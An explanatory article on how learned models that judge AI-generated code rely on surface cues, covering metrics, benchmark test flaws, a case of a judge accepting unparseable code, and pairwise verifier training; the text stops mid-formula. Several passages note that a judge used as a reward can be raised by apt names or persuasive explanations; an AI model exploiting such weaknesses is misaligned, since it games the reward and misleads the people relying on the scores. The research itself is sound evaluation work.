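# Shortcut learning in models that judge AI-generated code

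## What a code judge does and what counts as a shortcut

A code judge is a learned model that reads a specification, usually a paragraph of ordinary English stating what a program must do, and a candidate, which is code that another model has generated. Without running the code, the judge gives a verdict on whether the candidate is functionally correct, meaning that it behaves as the specification requires on every valid input. Developers use code judges to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, to supply the reward when they train code-writing models, and to do part of the work of code review. The concern is that a judge can base its verdict on how the code looks instead of what it does.

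In *CodeJudge*, Tong and Zhang (2024) give the example of a function that should sort the letters of each word alphabetically while keeping the words and spaces in place, so that "hello world" becomes "ehllo dlorw". Their reference solution splits the sentence at the spaces, sorts the letters of each word, joins them with `''.join(...)`, and then joins the words. One incorrect candidate is the same except that it omits the inner `join`. Python's `sorted` returns a list of letters, but the outer `join` accepts only strings, so the function fails with an error on every sentence. A correct candidate looks clumsier. It reads the sentence one character at a time, collecting letters until it reaches a space and then sorting them. It takes thirteen lines where the reference and the incorrect candidate take five, so someone skimming the two candidates might well pick the shorter, incorrect one.

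Running both on a single sentence would settle the matter, but running code to check it is often impractical. Many tasks come with no tests, or with tests that miss the corner cases, and for work such as web scraping a tester must first build stand-ins for the outside systems, as Tong and Zhang point out. Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) add in *CodeScore* that every task has its own software dependencies, that running each candidate on each test takes a lot of computing time, and that generated code may delete files or carry a virus, so it has to run in isolation. For whole repositories, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-RM* that unit tests from real GitHub projects are often too specific, and that some are unrelated to the issue the code should fix. Pass-or-fail results also cannot rank two attempts that both pass. A team with enough money can handle the computing time and the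 isolation, but missing tests are a harder problem because somebody has to know the right outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes the use of judge models where tests are missing.

### Three ways to score code without running it

Reference-based metrics came before code judges. They are related to code judges but strictly speaking distinct, since they compare the candidate with a known correct solution. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of tokens that the candidate and reference share. Dong and colleagues use a bubble sort to show that BLEU can score broken code above correct code. BLEU gives 0.961 out of 1 to a copy in which the comparison `>` has become a single `=`, which is a syntax error, but 0.204 to a correct bubble sort with different names and an early exit.

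CodeBERTScore (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) loosens the matching. A pretrained code model turns each token of the reference and the candidate into a vector, reading the specification before each as context. The metric then drops the specification's tokens and finds the most similar reference token for each candidate token, using cosine similarity. The average of these best similarities is the precision. The same search from the reference side gives the recall, and the final score combines the two. The metric never determines what the code returns, so the score still measures resemblance to one correct solution, though with more tolerance for other ways of writing it. That tolerance helps in a Java example from the paper, where the reference returns the position of an item in a collection. BLEU ranks a function that only checks whether the item is present above a correct rewrite, while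 CodeBERTScore ranks the correct rewrite higher.

CodeScore is a borderline case of a code judge. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained code models to predict the share of tests that a candidate would pass. The model takes the candidate along with the reference, the specification, or both. It is a code judge in the full sense when it gets the specification without the reference.

A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to assess code but not trained for the task. In *ICE-Score*, Zhuo (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo the problem and the candidate code, told it to identify the required functions and check the code against them, and had it return a score from 0 to 4. A reference solution is optional. Tong and Zhang's CodeJudge uses two prompts. The model first writes an analysis of what the specification requires and which requirements the code misses, then turns that analysis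 into a yes or a no. In a second version, the model looks for errors from a fixed list of eight types, and a formula weights them by severity to give a score between 0 and 1. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of prompted judges in software engineering, cites a benchmark that compares 26 of them. It describes the approach as "promising but fragile" because verdicts shift with the choice of model, the format of the task and the wording of the prompt.

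Trained verifiers learn the job from labelled code. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on correct and incorrect attempts by an AI agent to repair real software. The verifier reads the task description, the final patch and the trajectory, which is the log of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. It predicts a single token, YES or NO, and the score is the share of probability that falls on YES:

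s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Shum and colleagues score trajectories by the same formula with a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. This kind of verifier runs nothing itself, although the log may well contain the results of commands that the agent ran. The log also contains much that is not code, and Jain and colleagues report that their verifier could give the agent's stated thoughts more weight than the patch.

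Tong and Zhang scored four candidates for the alphabetizing task with several of these methods. ICE-Score and CodeJudge worked here without the reference solution.

| Candidate | Passes tests | BLEU | CodeBERTScore (F1) | ICE-Score (0–4) | CodeJudge (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with one call missing | no | 0.779 | 0.990 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Function with an empty body | no | 0.010 | 0.796 | 2.0 | 0 |
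| Reference with a variable renamed | yes | 0.858 | 0.976 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Correct rewrite, different method | yes | 0.231 | 0.800 | 3.0 | 1 |

CodeBERTScore gives the crashing copy the highest score. Renaming one variable, which doesn't change what the function does, lowers the score more than removing a call the function needs to work. The scores for the correct rewrite and a function that does nothing differ by only 0.004. ICE-Score ranks correct code above incorrect code but gives the near miss and the empty function the same score. CodeJudge's perfect column should be read with some caution because its designers picked the example and it is a single problem.

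### Surface cues, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A surface cue is a property of the text that can change while the code's behaviour stays the same. Examples include variable names, comments, length, layout and the words that the code shares with another text. Word overlap depends on which text the code is compared with. In the alphabetizing task, the broken copy shares nearly all its tokens with the reference solution, while the correct rewrite, with variables such as `current_word`, shares more vocabulary with the specification.

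The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations and shortcuts. For any task, some features of the input are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the right answer is spurious, even if it is perfect. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a land bird photographed at a lake. What counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the spurious one. Similarly, a model that rates readability should consider names and comments, but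 a model that judges functional correctness should not base its verdict on them.

The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Water birds do spend their time on water, but if only the water-bird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the pictures were collected. Code judging plausibly has both kinds. Programmers who understand a problem probably tend to name things after it, and the same may be true of models. If most of the correct examples in a dataset came from one model that tends to write long comments, comment length would predict correctness in that dataset and perhaps nowhere else.

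A surface cue can carry real information about whether code is correct. Zhou and colleagues compared metrics with test results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using solutions generated by OpenAI's Codex model. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. BLEU, which only counts shared tokens, reached 0.481 in Java and 0.393 in Python, but 0.112 in C++. Zhuo, using fewer solutions per problem, found a lower average of 0.225 for BLEU over four languages. ICE-Score, a 2023 judge that prompts GPT-3.5, did somewhat better, at 0.336.

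A program's text, together with its language and libraries, determines what it does, so a reader who could trace it completely would learn nothing more about its correctness from the names in it. Actual models trace code imperfectly, as human reviewers do, and for long or obscure candidates, giving some weight to good naming may well make their verdicts better on average. A model is at fault when it follows such a cue even though the code's behaviour contradicts it, as when a candidate has apt names but omits a necessary call.

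Average accuracy on ordinary candidates can hide this fault because the cue and correctness agree in most of them. Formal tests for shortcuts therefore change one and hold the other fixed. Cases where the two disagree may also become more common once a judge's score is used as a reward, because training then favours anything that raises the score, including apt names.

BLEU follows overlap by construction, and nobody needs an experiment to find that out. With a learned judge no one wrote the rule down.

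### The precedent in language inference

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *HypoNLI* (2020) states that a proper decision should rely on both sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypothesis alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

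The explanation is how the data was made. Crowd workers were given a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit each label, and they fell into habits. They used "nobody" or "never" for a contradiction, and for an entailment they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". Gururangan and colleagues stress that the skew was in the dataset as a whole and that no individual example was wrong. The skew inflated the scores of the full models of the time, which saw both sentences. The best of the three they retested scored 93.4% on the examples that the one-sentence classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Since 72.7% is still far above chance, the model had also learned something about the relation between the sentences.

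Models could also guess the answer from word overlap between the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set to check whether models rely on this overlap. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though the words are the same. In the training data they examined, 2,158 examples supported the rule that a hypothesis follows if all its words occur in the premise, and 261 contradicted it. They tested four models, including BERT, then a leading language model. All four did well on the ordinary test set, but they mostly scored under 10% on examples where overlap pointed to the wrong answer, when guessing would have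 given 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, describe the same tendency in models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. These models lean towards "no match" when the questions share few words.

The problem persisted when language models began to write the data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could do well on model-written examples from the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody" and "never" are still the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis.

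Code judging has the same form. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the task as deciding whether code satisfies requirements in natural language, so the model again judges how two texts relate. Both of the older shortcuts have counterparts here. A judge could look only at the candidate code and accept whatever is tidy and well commented, or it could accept code that repeats the specification's words.

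The parallel has limits. Incorrect candidates are mostly failed attempts at correct code that nobody wrote to fit a label, so the crowd workers' habits have no direct equivalent. The inference models also learned their cues from thousands of labelled pairs, much as a trained verifier does. A prompted judge has had no such training for the task, so if it follows names or overlap, it must have picked that up elsewhere.

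## Scoring a judge against functional correctness

The first step in finding out whether a judge errs because it relies on surface cues is to measure how often it errs. Researchers collect candidates whose correctness they already know, ask the judge whether each one is correct, and compare its verdicts with the known answers, or labels. The labels nearly always come from running tests, so a judge's score is only as reliable as those tests.

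### Labels from tests

A test runs the code on one input and checks the result. A candidate usually counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem, and as incorrect otherwise. Functionally correct code gives the right result on every valid input, but a test suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of, so a weak suite passes some incorrect code. Faulty suites also fail some correct code, usually because they check for something the specification doesn't require.

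Test suites can be weak enough to pass functions that do nothing. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked the tests of CoderEval, a collection of 230 Java and 230 Python problems, before using them to test judges. A function with an empty body passed the tests for 9 Java problems. A function that only returned a fixed value, such as `null` or 0, passed for another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. The reference solution failed the tests for 20 Java and 39 Python problems. The researchers dropped all of these problems, which left 184 in Java and 190 in Python. Such checks catch only the most obvious gaps. For example, a suite that never tries an empty list will still pass a function that does most of the job but crashes on one.

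Requiring more tests per problem reduces this kind of error. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo et al., 2024) set a minimum number of tests for each level of difficulty (more than 80 for the middle level), and only 457 of the 5,000 problems it considered had enough. Another way to reduce the error is differential fuzzing, where a program generates many inputs and compares the candidate's outputs with those of a reference solution.

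Faulty tests are harder to spot, because a wrongly failed candidate looks like any other failure. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem's specification is a bug report or feature request from GitHub, and its tests are mostly the ones the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Engineers had screened the set for unfair tests in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

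In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the benchmark's description mentions only one.

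The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. OpenAI picked ones that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests should be common among those. The error rate for the whole benchmark is still at least 16%, since about 82 of its 500 problems are flawed even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, had been confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%.

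OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers named thin coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI's automated pipeline, which used AI agents to inspect the tasks, flagged it as the main problem in only 4.1%, so weak tests seem easier to miss than strict ones.

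*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much wrong code passes the tests. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR scaled the models' results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

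The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the style was poor or the code was too long. Only the first group is functionally incorrect, so the share of passing patches that are incorrect must be smaller than half, though it is clearly not negligible. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 issues, and found a valid patch for just one issue. That result is much more favorable to the tests than OpenAI's audit, but the sample is tiny and METR did not seek out problems that models kept failing.

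Errors in the test-based labels affect the judge's score. A judge is marked wrong when it accepts a good fix whose function name differs from the one the tests expect, or when it spots a bug the tests missed. Crupi and colleagues found a few cases of the second kind when they read a sample of their judges' errors. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will score 90%, and a gap of two or three points between two judges may not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

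### Error rates and the share of correct candidates

With labels in hand, a judge can go wrong in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Someone who uses the judge to filter code usually wants to know a third thing, its precision, which is the share of accepted candidates that are in fact correct. Precision depends on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with:

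precision = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

where p is the share of correct candidates, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate.

The share of a judge's acceptances that are right depends on how many of the candidates are correct, as well as on the judge. For example, a judge might accept 85% of correct code and 40% of incorrect code. If half of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 425 of the 500 correct ones and 200 of the 500 incorrect ones, so 68% of its acceptances are right. If only a tenth are correct, the same judge accepts 85 correct candidates and 360 incorrect ones, so 19% of its acceptances are right.

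| Measure | Half the candidates correct | A tenth correct |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 15% | 15% |
| Precision | 68% | 19% |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It can be misleading when most candidates are of one kind. If only a tenth are correct, a judge that rejects everything without reading it scores 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct code accepted and the share of incorrect code rejected, so that judge scores 50%. But the average hides which kind of error a judge makes. A judge that accepts 85% of correct code and 40% of incorrect code has a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, and so does a stricter judge that accepts 60% of correct code and 15% of incorrect code. If a tenth of the candidates are correct,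 precision, the share of accepted code that is correct, is 19% for the first judge and 31% for the stricter one.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the judge and the tests agree beyond chance. If they agree on a share A of the candidates, and would agree on a share C if their verdicts were assigned at random in the same proportions, kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C). It is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa also varies with the share of correct candidates (see the table), so comparing kappas from two datasets is risky. It also treats both kinds of error alike.

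The false acceptance rate seems the steadiest of these figures and is probably the most useful for studying surface cues, but it still depends on which incorrect candidates the judge sees. The same judge will have a higher rate on a dataset full of hard negatives, meaning incorrect candidates that closely resemble correct ones, than on one full of empty functions and syntax errors. The alphabetizing function that lacks a single `join` is an example of a hard negative.

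### Scores, rankings and selection

Many judges return a number instead of a yes or no, so the user has to pick a threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones at every threshold, avoids this choice. It equals the chance that a randomly picked correct candidate scores higher than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't show whether any one threshold works well in practice. It can also overstate a judge's ability when researchers pool candidates from many problems. A judge that recognises easy problems and gives high scores to everything written for them will get a good AUC, though it may be unable to tell two attempts at the same problem apart.

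A user may also want to read the score as a probability, so that about 80% of candidates scored 0.8 turn out to be correct. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from this. The usual method groups candidates by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct candidates in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A judge can have a low calibration error and still be no help in choosing between candidates. For example, if a tenth of the candidates are correct, a judge that gives them all the same score of 0.1 has zero calibration error.

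Best-of-N selection directly tests how well a judge picks a correct program from several candidates. A model writes N candidates for each problem, the judge picks the one it scores highest, and researchers report how often that pick passes the tests. If single attempts pass 40% of the time and at least one of eight attempts passes on 70% of problems, random picking gives 40%, a perfect judge gives 70%, and a real judge should fall somewhere between. Without these two reference points, a best-of-N result mostly reflects how good the code-writing model is, because the judge's choice makes no difference on problems where every candidate passes or every candidate fails. The result also depends only on the top-ranked candidate, so a single incorrect program with a very high score can lose a problem, however well the judge ranked the other seven.

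Judges sometimes give no usable verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, returned a verdict in the required form on about 99% of inputs. A general Qwen model did so on about 44%, often because it kept generating text until it reached the length limit. In the CoderEval study, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no verdict on 22% of the Python functions. Results can change a good deal depending on whether researchers drop such cases or count them as errors. The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, a GPT-based judge's accuracy on one task fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the prompt contained a distraction, even though the candidates were unchanged.

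### Results for judges from 2023 to 2025

CodeJudge-Eval illustrates why the choice of measure matters. Zhao and colleagues had 16 models write Python solutions to programming-contest and interview problems and ran them on all the tests. A judge must then say how each solution did. The easy version offers three answers: correct, syntax error, or some other error. The hard version has nine, because the judge must also name the combination of wrong outputs, crashes and timeouts. They kept at most one solution per outcome for each problem, which gave 1,860 solutions, about a tenth of them correct.

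Because "some other error" is the right answer for 81% of the solutions in the easy version, a judge can score 81% by always giving it. Zhao and colleagues therefore prefer macro F1. For each answer, they take the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of true cases that the judge finds), and then average over the three answers with equal weight. These are the results for the easy version, on a scale of 100:

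| Judge | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 81.2 | 29.9 |
| Random answers | 33.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84.3 | 38.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 80.1 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.1 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 9.6 | 4.6 |

Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is almost exactly what a judge would get by calling everything correct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is slightly lower than that of a judge that doesn't read the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still has the highest macro F1 of the models, at a modest 51. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised its score to 55.7 and GPT-4o's to 52.5, so part of the weakness came from misunderstanding the task. A model that could solve a problem could not always judge other solutions to it. GPT-4o solved 120 of the problems but accurately judged other models' solutions for only 31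 of those.

The better models beat the simple strategies on macro F1, which rules out constant or random answers. Zhao and colleagues go too far in taking this as a sign that the models' verdicts don't rest on simple tricks. A judge that relied on descriptive names or tidy layout would also beat those strategies if correct code in the dataset tended to have those features.

The CoderEval study reports the two error rates separately, which makes it easier to interpret. Crupi and colleagues asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. The judges saw the description and the function but no reference solution. The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023. In Java it accepted 72% of the functions that passed the tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python it accepted 46% and 35%. Its kappa was 0.21 in Java,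 which Crupi and colleagues put at the very bottom of "fair" agreement, and 0.10 in Python, which they put at the very bottom of "weak". By the formula above, if a tenth of the candidates were correct, the Java rates would mean that about 14% of the functions it accepted were correct. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B hardly distinguished passing functions from failing ones, accepting 82% of the former and 79% of the latter in Java.

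Missing context does not fully explain the judges' errors. Many of the functions call code that the judge cannot see, but the results were similar when Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis on self-contained functions only. They also read a sample of the errors from all eight judges. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge had overlooked a bug, such as the absence of a null check that the description required. In 32% it lacked context, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejections (33%) was that the judge criticised statements that were not in the code or missed requirements that the code did meet.

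Crupi and colleagues also report that the judges underrate code written by people. For GPT-4-turbo in Java, the average gap between verdict and label was −0.47 for human code and positive for code from every model. This is partly because the human functions were the reference solutions, and the study had already dropped those that failed their tests, so their gap could not be positive. But a gap of −0.47 also means that GPT-4-turbo accepted only 53% of the human functions, against 72% of correct Java functions overall. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model, which would make style a surface cue. Difficulty may also contribute, because correct code from models comes from problems that models can solve, whereas the human solutions cover the hard ones as well.

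In a follow-up experiment, Crupi and colleagues tested more directly what the verdicts depend on. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a small bug inserted by a tool and one with changes that kept the behaviour the same, such as a renamed variable or a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. Some of the models' apparent skill at finding bugs may therefore be a tendency to reject any code that looks slightly odd. But GPT-4-turbo's verdicts depended at least partly on behaviour, since in Python it rejected 97% of the buggy versions and only 36% of the rewrites.

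*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; later published at ACL 2026) introduced the harder test that stronger judges needed. It contains 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and 26 models had to identify which was which. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. The answers are solutions to a problem in 2,103 pairs, repairs of a failed solution in 2,409, and test cases in 840. Models that were strong at the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers, so the errors tend to be subtle. The judges saw each pair in both orders to limit the effect of lucky guesses. Changing the order alone substantially changed their accuracy.

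Models that reason at length before answering did clearly better than those that don't. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from 2025, beat models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to perfect on JudgeBench, an older and more general benchmark, but not on these pairs. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the code.

When a judge compares two candidates and exactly one is correct, it never has to reject both, so the comparison can't measure its false acceptance rate. A judge that reliably picks the better of two answers might still accept most wrong code when it sees one candidate at a time. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did worse when they saw candidates one at a time. They also found that judges did better when they saw the comments and explanations around the code along with the code. Perhaps the explanations help a judge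 follow the logic, or perhaps correct answers come with more convincing explanations. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

None of these three studies covers a judge released in 2026, and a recent paper may still use an older judge. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to assess code from nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It reports that this judge scores 74.66% on CodeJudgeBench, where guessing gets 50%. On 450 completions, the judge's ratings correlated well with people's (0.81), but both were rating how relevant and helpful the code was. DevBench tests functional correctness separately by running the code, so this correlation doesn't measure how well a 2025 judge detects wrong code by a 2026 model.

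### How many attempts hide false acceptances

Researchers often let a code-writing model try each problem several times and report Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The score is the average over all problems. When tests decide which attempts succeed, Pass@k is a sensible measure of what a model can do at its best.

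When a judge decides which attempts pass, every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to count as a success. Suppose a model never writes correct code and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects 32 attempts in a row is 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3%, so the model's Pass@32 is about 97%. Real errors are not independent, because a judge that rejects one wrong attempt at a problem will tend to reject similar ones. This makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

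Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, came across a drastic case while repeating an older evaluation. The evaluation used 421 short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, a similar collection. Three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, wrote the answers: the original, one trained further with rewards from tests, and one trained further with rewards from a judge. The judge in the evaluation was the larger Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. It saw the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and had to reply with a single character, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

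In the first run, each version wrote 32 answers per problem, and about 0.4% of the answers were not valid Python. For the second run, Fetanat downloaded the released models and generated 128 answers per problem on different hardware. The original model behaved as before, but 66.90% of the judge-rewarded version's answers and 63.04% of the test-rewarded version's were not valid Python and so could not run. Nearly all of these failures involved an extra closing bracket or one of the wrong kind, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`.

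The judge's scores barely moved. For the judge-rewarded version, Pass@32 went from 96.67% to 93.95%. With all 128 attempts, the second run looked like this:

| Version | Answers that parse | Pass@128, judge | Pass@128, judge and parser | Pass@128, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.60% | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Rewarded by tests | 36.96% | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
| Rewarded by a judge | 33.10% | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

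The judge's verdicts partly reflected the damage, but allowing many attempts per problem hid it. For the judge-rewarded version, the judge accepted 83.35% of the answers that parsed and 60.56% of those that didn't. With one attempt per problem, it scored this version 16 points below the original. With 128 attempts, the gap was 0.71 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while the tests still showed a gap of almost 16. The judge's errors were also not independent across attempts. If they had been, a judge that accepts most answers would have accepted at least one on practically every problem, but it rejected all 128 answers on 15 problems.

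A parser would have caught the damage immediately, since checking whether Python can read a program takes almost no time and needs neither tests nor execution. When Fetanat required answers to parse as well as satisfy the judge, the single-attempt score of the judge-rewarded version fell by 40.51 points, compared with 0.19 for the original. He recommends reporting the share of answers that parse next to any judge-based score. This is sensible, but many answers that parse still fail.

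The incident supports only limited conclusions, because it happened once and nobody knows why. The records lack checksums of the original model files and the full settings of the first run, so the cause could be a corrupted file, a fault in loading the models or a change in how they format text. The version rewarded by tests broke in the same way, so the incident is not evidence that training against a judge teaches a model to write broken code. Fetanat also couldn't confirm that each stored verdict belonged to the right answer for the two damaged versions, although a spot check on the original model matched 99.69% of the time.

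A controlled experiment in the same study avoids these doubts. Fetanat took the original model's answers, 32 per problem, and added a surplus bracket to some of them. The judge had accepted 84.1% of these answers before the change and still accepted 60.2% afterwards. With about 60% of all answers broken, the judge's Pass@32 fell by only 0.24 points. With practically all of them broken, it was still 91.92%, although the true figure was zero. The experiment shows that the judge tolerates a small edit that stops the code from working, but doesn't quite show why. The judge may have relied on the answer's resemblance to the reference solution, or it may have treated the bracket as a typing error. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, given the same instructions, was stricter. It accepted about 30% of the unparseable damaged answers from the judge-rewarded version.

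The test scores in the table are also flawed, because the MBPP prompts don't mention the function name that the tests call. A correct function under another name fails, just like the renamed fix to `get_annotation`. When Fetanat supplied the names and had the original model write new answers, its Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. Combined with its HumanEval results, that would mean the model solved roughly 85% of all 421 problems, compared with 97.15% according to the judge. Most of the original model's 53-point gap therefore seems to come from the tests, and only about 12 points would remain.

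There is no such rerun for the damaged versions, so 28.27% surely understates what the judge-rewarded version could solve. But missing names cannot explain approvals of code that doesn't parse. The gap between 96.44% and 66.51% represents 126 problems on which Python could not parse any answer the judge accepted.

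## How judges are trained and where shortcuts can enter

A trained verifier learns from the same kind of test-based labels that researchers use to evaluate it. Its training data contains thousands of candidates that passed or failed, and training adjusts its scores to reflect whatever distinguishes the two groups. Correct behaviour distinguishes them, but the length of the code or patterns typical of the model that wrote it might too.

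### Building the training set

Training starts with specifications that come with tests. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, used 24,000 programming-contest problems from DeepCoder, a dataset of problems that each have at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, began with 774 Java problems and dropped 52 with unreliable tests, most of which failed the same checks as in the CoderEval study.

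Next, code models write candidate solutions. Crupi and colleagues had five small models write ten solutions each for every problem. Removing duplicates and incomplete functions left 19,484 candidates for training. Zhu and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3-8B-Base, while it was learning to program by reinforcement learning, with test results as the reward. They kept its attempts, eight per problem, from the last 150 of 250 training steps. A model that is still improving produces both good and bad solutions, and a judge needs examples of both.

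The tests then label each candidate. In both projects only code that passed every test counted as correct.

The last step before training is to turn the labelled candidates into examples. In yes/no training, the model reads one candidate and predicts its label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Crupi and colleagues trained their judges this way, and Shum and colleagues did the same for SWE-RM, which scores the logs of software agents. Pairwise training shows the model a correct and an incorrect candidate for the same specification. A third option is to show the model a longer list in which it must find the only correct program.

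### The pairwise loss

CodeScaler learns from pairs. The model gives each candidate a score r, and the loss for a specification q with a correct candidate c⁺ and an incorrect one c⁻ is

loss = −log σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that c⁺ is the better candidate. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the correct candidate scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower.

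Nothing in the loss depends on why one candidate is correct, so any feature that separates the pair can lower it. Suppose a model can see only which candidate has more comments, and gives that candidate w extra points. If the correct candidate has more comments in a share p of the pairs, the average loss is

−p log σ(w) − (1 − p) log σ(−w)

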